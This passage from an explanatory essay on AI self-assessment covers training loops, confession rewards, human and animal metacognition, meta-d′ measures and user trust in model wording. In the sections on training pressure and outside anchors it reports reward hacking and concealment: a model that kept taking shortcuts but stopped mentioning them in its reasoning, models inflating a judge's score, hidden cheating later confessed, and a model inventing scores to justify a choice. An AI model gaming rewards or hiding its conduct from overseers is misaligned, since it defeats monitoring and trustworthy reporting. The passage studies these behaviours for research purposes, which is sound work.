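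Developers can look for warning signs without knowing the correct answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the size of the majority for each problem and how often the leading answer changes. These measures can reveal instability, but they can't distinguish a large, stable majority for 1640 from one for 1656.

### Pressure on what models report

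Training can also distort self-assessment by rewarding or punishing what a model writes about its own conduct. Google described an accidental case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

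The model was penalized when its reasoning mentioned a shortcut, so it could avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. If it learned to stop mentioning shortcuts, a self-assessment loop that checks written reasoning for problems would miss more of them. Training could also remove expressions of doubt, such as "I may be confusing two dates," without making the dates more accurate, if raters preferred answers that sound sure.

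*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to remove a model's incentive to hide its faults. After giving its main answer, a version of GPT-5 wrote a separate "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions. During training, OpenAI scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the main answer. Suppose a model gets 1 point by cheating on a task. If it lost that point by admitting the cheating, it would score higher by staying silent. With separate scores, the model keeps the point and can get another by admitting what it did.

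The model often confessed to faults that its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. The method still depends on a judge that can recognise an honest confession. OpenAI hopes that admitting a fault is usually easier than inventing a convincing cover story. Confessions are also better suited to misconduct than to ordinary mistakes, because a model that gives 1640 as the date of João's death without detecting the error cannot report it.

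Like the calibration reward, a confession reward depends on whether a report is true, regardless of whether it is welcome. A model should lose reward for admitting to a shortcut it never took, just as it does for claiming too little confidence.

### Which loops need an outside anchor

The calibration reward includes $c$, the result of comparing an answer with a reference answer. Rewards for certainty or agreement include no such comparison, so a model can maximise them while being wrong about everything. More training cannot correct this, because the reward is already at its maximum. Any loop that trains a model to give better answers therefore needs some check against the facts, unless it stops while confidence and correctness are still correlated.

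Separating the judge from the model is not enough to stop the model from inflating its score. Zhao and colleagues measured certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. Updating the judge along with the model prevented this in their experiments. But both judges measured only certainty, so it is not surprising that He and colleagues saw the same reward decline later.

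Running a program or checking a formal proof can also serve as an anchor in place of a person, because the result does not depend on the model's confidence. In a study by He and colleagues, models even checked their own work, on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Such an expression is hard to find but easy to evaluate. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. In the base models, reward accuracy dropped at around step 200, as the models began to exploit the check, and then recovered.

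Self-checking worked there because the model could use arithmetic to find its mistake. Checking a date from memory is less reliable, since a model that relies on the same memory that produced 1640 will probably judge the date correct. A loop that trains on historical facts would need to check answers against a reliable record.

A few problems with known answers may be enough to limit the damage. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using them to find the point at which accuracy peaks, and stopping training there. A system that uses confidence only to decide when to abstain or search also needs some checked answers to set its threshold. Its weights don't change afterwards, so it can keep using that threshold as long as the questions remain similar. Training on confidence changes how confidence relates to correctness, so a developer has to keep checking new answers as training continues.

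## How machine self-assessment differs from human metacognition

Developers can check whether a model's confidence matches the accuracy of its answers, as psychologists have long done with people. Psychologists have found that people judge their own knowledge largely from indirect signs and can be confidently wrong about why they made a choice, so human self-assessment is a lower standard for comparison than one might expect.

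### How people judge what they know

In a typical experiment, people study a list of words and predict how likely they are to remember each one. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* compares the two main theories of how they do this and finds that most of the evidence favours the one in which people infer the strength of a memory from cues. The other theory holds that people read the strength of each memory directly. Brain imaging gives it some support, because regions active during recall are also active during these predictions.

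The psychologist Asher Koriat set out the best-known version of the cue theory in 1997. Some cues come from the material, such as how common a word is, and some from the conditions of study, such as how long the word stays on screen. Others come from the person's own processing, such as how easily the word comes to mind. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* lists concreteness and emotional content among the cues that predict memory, and type size among those with little or no effect on it.

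*Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically* describes an experiment in which people expected to remember words in large type better than words in small type, although size made no difference to their memory. They still expected this after the researchers told them that size didn't matter. The effect disappeared when the words were printed in alternating capital and lowercase letters, which made both sizes equally awkward to read, so people had apparently mistaken ease of reading for ease of remembering.

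A valid cue can also mislead if people rely on it too much. Serra and Shanks (2023), in *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, had students rank their knowledge of ten subjects, study facts from each, predict their recall and then take a test. The students remembered more in the subjects they knew well but were also most overconfident in those subjects.

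People's explanations of their own choices can be less reliable than their confidence judgments. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared a row of clothing items. They chose the item on the far right about four times as often as the one on the far left, but said they had chosen based on the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

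Nisbett and Wilson also ran the comparison that Song and colleagues demand for language models. They asked outsiders to guess which lists of words had influenced other people's answers in an experiment. The outsiders' guesses agreed closely with what the participants believed had influenced them, but not with what actually had. Both groups seem to have relied on the same everyday theories about causes. Because both did badly, the result shows only that people lacked access to this influence. It doesn't rule out that they have an advantage over outsiders in other judgments about themselves.

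### Detecting errors without awareness

When someone presses the wrong key, electrodes on the scalp record a negative voltage that peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds later. This error negativity is larger than the response to a correct key press. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that it was just as large whether or not people reported the error. Other laboratories replicated the finding, and many researchers concluded that the brain detects errors without awareness.

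Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, argue that people may partly notice an error without reporting it. In their experiment, people judged whether each response had been correct, then bet money on that judgement. When people made an error but bet heavily that they had been right, the brain's error signal was no larger than after correct responses. On this account, earlier studies had counted partly noticed errors as unnoticed.

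*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* defends the older view. It argues that a signal after unreported errors must come from an unconscious mechanism, and that this mechanism might trigger awareness when it responds strongly enough. The second point is a good one because it explains why the signal is often larger when people notice their errors. But the first assumes that people were unaware of the errors they didn't report, and the betting experiment gives reason to doubt that.

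The signal may not be a reliable sign of awareness in either case. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) hid the target in a task so that people could tell they had made an error without knowing the right response. People could be aware of these errors when the signal was absent.

Behaviour gives better evidence for unconscious monitoring. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* notes that people can correct eye movements without remembering either the error or the correction, and examines whether the same is true of typing. *Working Memory and Consciousness* describes an experiment by Charles and colleagues in which people detected their errors more often than chance even when they had not consciously seen the stimulus. Because they deliberately judged each response, the experiment shows that people can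 assess a decision about something they did not consciously see, but not that the assessment was unconscious. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the researchers in that experiment, still listed error detection among unconscious processes in a February 2026 lecture at the Collège de France.

Shalgi and Deouell limit their argument to slips, which are errors people make despite having the information they need. Mistakes are harder to detect because that information is missing. People can still detect some mistakes, since participants in the hidden-target experiment could tell that they were wrong without knowing the right response. A model that has learned when João IV died but writes 1640 has made something like a slip. If it never learned the date, monitoring cannot supply it, though a sign of general uncertainty might still prompt a search.

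### Animals that decline a test

Animals cannot describe their doubts, so researchers let them skip hard questions. In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues reported on a dolphin that had learned to give one response to a 2,100-hertz tone and another to any lower tone. A third response let it skip the trial. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, which it found hardest to distinguish from the 2,100-hertz tone.

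The dolphin could have learned that certain tones seldom led to a reward. Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys made this explanation less likely. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. It made this choice before seeing the options. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test earned a less attractive pellet. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests Hampton made them take. They also declined more often when he had shown them no picture.

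Peter Carruthers accepts such results but thinks we can explain them without assuming that the monkeys have thoughts about their own thoughts. In his first-order reading, beliefs and desires vary in strength. A monkey with a faint memory of the picture only weakly expects any choice to bring a peanut, so it finds the certain pellet more attractive. The strength of its memory affects its choice, but the monkey does not have to represent itself as remembering or forgetting.

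Smith's group later delayed feedback until the end of a block of trials, which made it harder for monkeys to connect rewards with particular stimuli. The results are evidence against simple conditioning, but not against Carruthers's explanation, because a weak belief can guide a choice without feedback. *Studies of Primate Metacognition* (2023) concludes that existing primate data meet two of Kammerer and Frankish's three conditions for introspection, and that the third may be harder to test.

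Carruthers's first-order reading also fits Ackerman's Delegate Game, where a model may delegate simply because no answer has a high probability. The behaviour is no less useful under this reading, whether in a monkey or a model.

### What awareness would add

In *What Is Consciousness, and Could Machines Have It?* (2017), Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider distinguish two abilities that people often group together as consciousness. Global availability means many processes, such as memory, speech and planning, can use the same piece of information. Self-monitoring means a system represents its own processing, including how likely it is to be wrong.

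Dehaene and colleagues argue that self-monitoring and global availability can each occur without the other. A typist may slow down after an error without consciously noticing it, which is self-monitoring without global availability. Someone else may be able to report and reason about what they saw but be a poor judge of whether they saw it correctly. The researchers thought that the machines of 2017 mostly performed the equivalent of unconscious processing, and that a machine with both abilities would behave as though it were conscious.

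The distinction helps explain what awareness could add to a self-assessment loop that already works. When an outside program uses a probe's score to start a search, the score triggers one fixed action. If the model writes "I may be confusing the year he became king with the year he died", it can use that doubt to search for the right event, qualify its answer, or check other dates it gave for the same king. Global availability therefore makes a loop more flexible, although a written sentence gives a model only some of what Dehaene and colleagues describe.

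The review *Metacognition* explains the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness, in which information is available for report and action, and phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like. In a 2018 reply to Dehaene and colleagues, Olivia Carter and others objected that a definition of consciousness based on functions leaves out experience.

Dehaene and colleagues anticipated this objection. They pointed out that when people lose these functions, they also lose the experience, as in blindsight, where patients with brain damage respond to objects they say they cannot see. This is good evidence that the functions and the experience are connected in people, but it does not show that the same functions would produce experience in a machine, which lacks many other things that human brains share.

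Two systems that take the same measurements and make the same decisions will correct the same errors, even if only one of them feels doubt. This holds even if Proust is right that people need feelings to weigh their uncertainty.

### A measure that corrects for ability

AUROC is a poor way to compare how well people and models assess their own answers, because it also depends on how good they are at the task. Someone with clear evidence for their answers also has clear evidence for judging whether they are right. Psychologists therefore use a measure called meta-d′.

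It starts with ability at the task. Suppose someone has to say whether sentences are positive or negative. Let $H$ be the share of positive sentences they call positive, and $F$ the share of negative sentences they call positive. Their sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, $d'$ is about 2. A person who simply says "positive" more often raises both $H$ and $F$, so $d'$ separates ability from a preference for one answer.

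Meta-d′ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce equally informative confidence ratings. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A value of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means they reflect only some of it. A value above 1 means the ratings also reflect other evidence, such as something the person noticed after answering.

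The correction can be large. An unbiased ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1 gets 69% of answers right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With a $d'$ of 2, it gets 84% right and its AUROC is 0.80. In both cases it uses its evidence perfectly, so its M-ratio is 1.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured the M-ratios of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Mistral model. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, all reliably below 1.

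AUROC and the M-ratio sometimes led to opposite conclusions. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. DeepSeek's higher AUROC came from an easier task, not from better use of its evidence.

Servajean and Servajean tested no people, so their figures do not show whether models are better or worse than humans. Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with two chatbots by asking both to predict American football games. Confidence was only weakly related to accuracy in every group, with rank correlations from 0.05 to 0.24 and no reliable differences between groups. This is not evidence that people and chatbots have similar abilities, because every group did poorly on games that are hard to predict. Liu and colleagues warn that such comparisons often use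 fewer than 50 questions.

A fair comparison needs the same questions and the same rating scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used meta-d′ to test how the scale affects models' results. Cacioli reports that changing it from 0–100 to 0–20 made a substantial difference, because models tend to give round numbers. Meta-d′ suits questions with two possible answers better than open questions, and it assumes that the evidence for each answer follows a normal distribution. Some researchers have recently disputed whether the M-ratio is fully independent of ability, even in people.

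In *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), Fleming proposes using measures such as the M-ratio to map introspection across species and machines. These measures can show how well confidence reflects the available evidence, but not how the confidence arises. A model whose confidence comes from token probabilities could have the same M-ratio as a person who evaluates each answer separately. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that their models truly monitor themselves.

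### What people and models have in common

Koriat later proposed that people feel confident when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare this to measuring the consistency of a model's outputs. If Koriat is right, people have the same weakness as semantic entropy, so someone whose every memory of João IV points to 1640 will be confident in that year even when it is the wrong answer.

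Yax and colleagues found that models' confidence began to follow the consistency of their outputs early in training, which suggests that models learn to use this cue first. Confidence began to follow accuracy only later, and only on familiar kinds of question. Familiarity with a subject thus helps models judge their accuracy, whereas it made people more overconfident in the experiment by Serra and Shanks.

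Both people and models tend to be overconfident before a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models estimated how well they would do at answering trivia questions, predicting football games and Academy Awards, and playing a sketch-guessing game. Both usually expected to do better than they did. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models were less overconfident when asked for their confidence separately from the answer, and that their confidence then varied with difficulty more like people's does.

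Models also give false accounts of their reasons, as when Claude Opus 4.1 invented scores to justify delegating a question. Liu and colleagues describe later work in which GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not. Nisbett and Wilson found that people often misreport the reasons for their own behavior, so matching them is not a high standard, but it is an improvement over GPT-4o.

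### Where people and models differ

A program can return a model to the same starting point any number of times. Servajean and Servajean ran 10,000 to 20,000 trials for each estimate and started a new conversation for every trial, so fatigue and learning from earlier trials could not affect the answers. A person who answers the same question ten times remembers the earlier answers. Repeated sampling can therefore directly measure in models what Koriat has to infer about people.

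Researchers can also obtain exact probabilities for an open model's possible answers. When a person gives one answer, researchers have no instrument to measure how likely the others were. These probabilities are available to the researcher, not to the model. Steyvers and Peters report that confidence derived from token probabilities usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than models' stated confidence does.

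Models learn expressions of doubt from human writing and can produce them on request. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 which property two carts share after they collide and stick together, and it correctly answered "velocity". When told to sound unsure, it gave the same answer but added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is false for carts that are stuck together. People can also pretend to be unsure, but slow answers and hesitant speech often reveal their real doubts, whereas a chatbot's delay may only mean that its server is busy.

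Many models start each session without any record of how they did before. In Cacioli's tests, for example, a model received each question with no information about the others, so it could not discover that it was doing badly. Developers can add a memory, but the model still has to use it. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models do not get better at predicting their own success as they become familiar with a task.

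The study by Cash and colleagues that Bittel describes suggests that even recent experience may not help chatbots judge their own performance. People who expected 18 right answers and got 15 would typically estimate about 16 afterwards. The chatbots did not correct their estimates in this way. Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. The results were collected over two years from models that are now old, so newer ones may do better.

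Better self-assessment in one area may not carry over to another. Researchers think that people judge their perception, memory and reasoning using some shared processes and some that are specific to each. In models, training can have a narrow effect. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on confidence ratings raised discrimination on a set of academic questions from 0.57 to 0.72. Discrimination stayed at 0.57 after training on a different kind of confidence judgement, and rose to 0.59 after training only on ratings for grade-school mathematics.

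The stored confidence signal in Gemma suggests that at least some models evaluate an answer before anyone asks them to. This weakens the case for another proposed difference. Steyvers and Peters thought that models might not evaluate their answers separately unless prompted, whereas people do so routinely.

### What users infer from a model's wording

People learn to judge each other's confidence from words, pauses and facial expressions. If they judge a model the same way, they may trust the wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's token probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The table compares how well the participants' estimates and the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

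| Model and type of question | AUROC of the model's probabilities | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than chance and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50–63% right. Users would see fewer errors in ordinary use, but the explanations would still do little to help them spot those errors.

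In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanation. People trusted an answer less when the model expressed doubt, which is sensible if the doubt is genuine. They also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence.

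The researchers then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People can learn from honest wording that an answer is doubtful, but they still need the knowledge or a source to replace it. When people in the study rejected a model's answer, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

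Better wording may not be enough, because people's expectations about machines affect how they interpret what they see. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern, then estimate how confident the agent was. They presented the agent as either a person or a machine, but generated its choices and response times in the same way. Participants consistently thought the machine was more confident.

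The effect also appeared with general-knowledge questions, but was smaller when the agent had to identify emotions. Changing what people believed about the agents' abilities changed how confident they thought the agents were. A user who expects a chatbot to be accurate may therefore read confidence into a plain answer such as "He died in 1640", even if it has expressed none.
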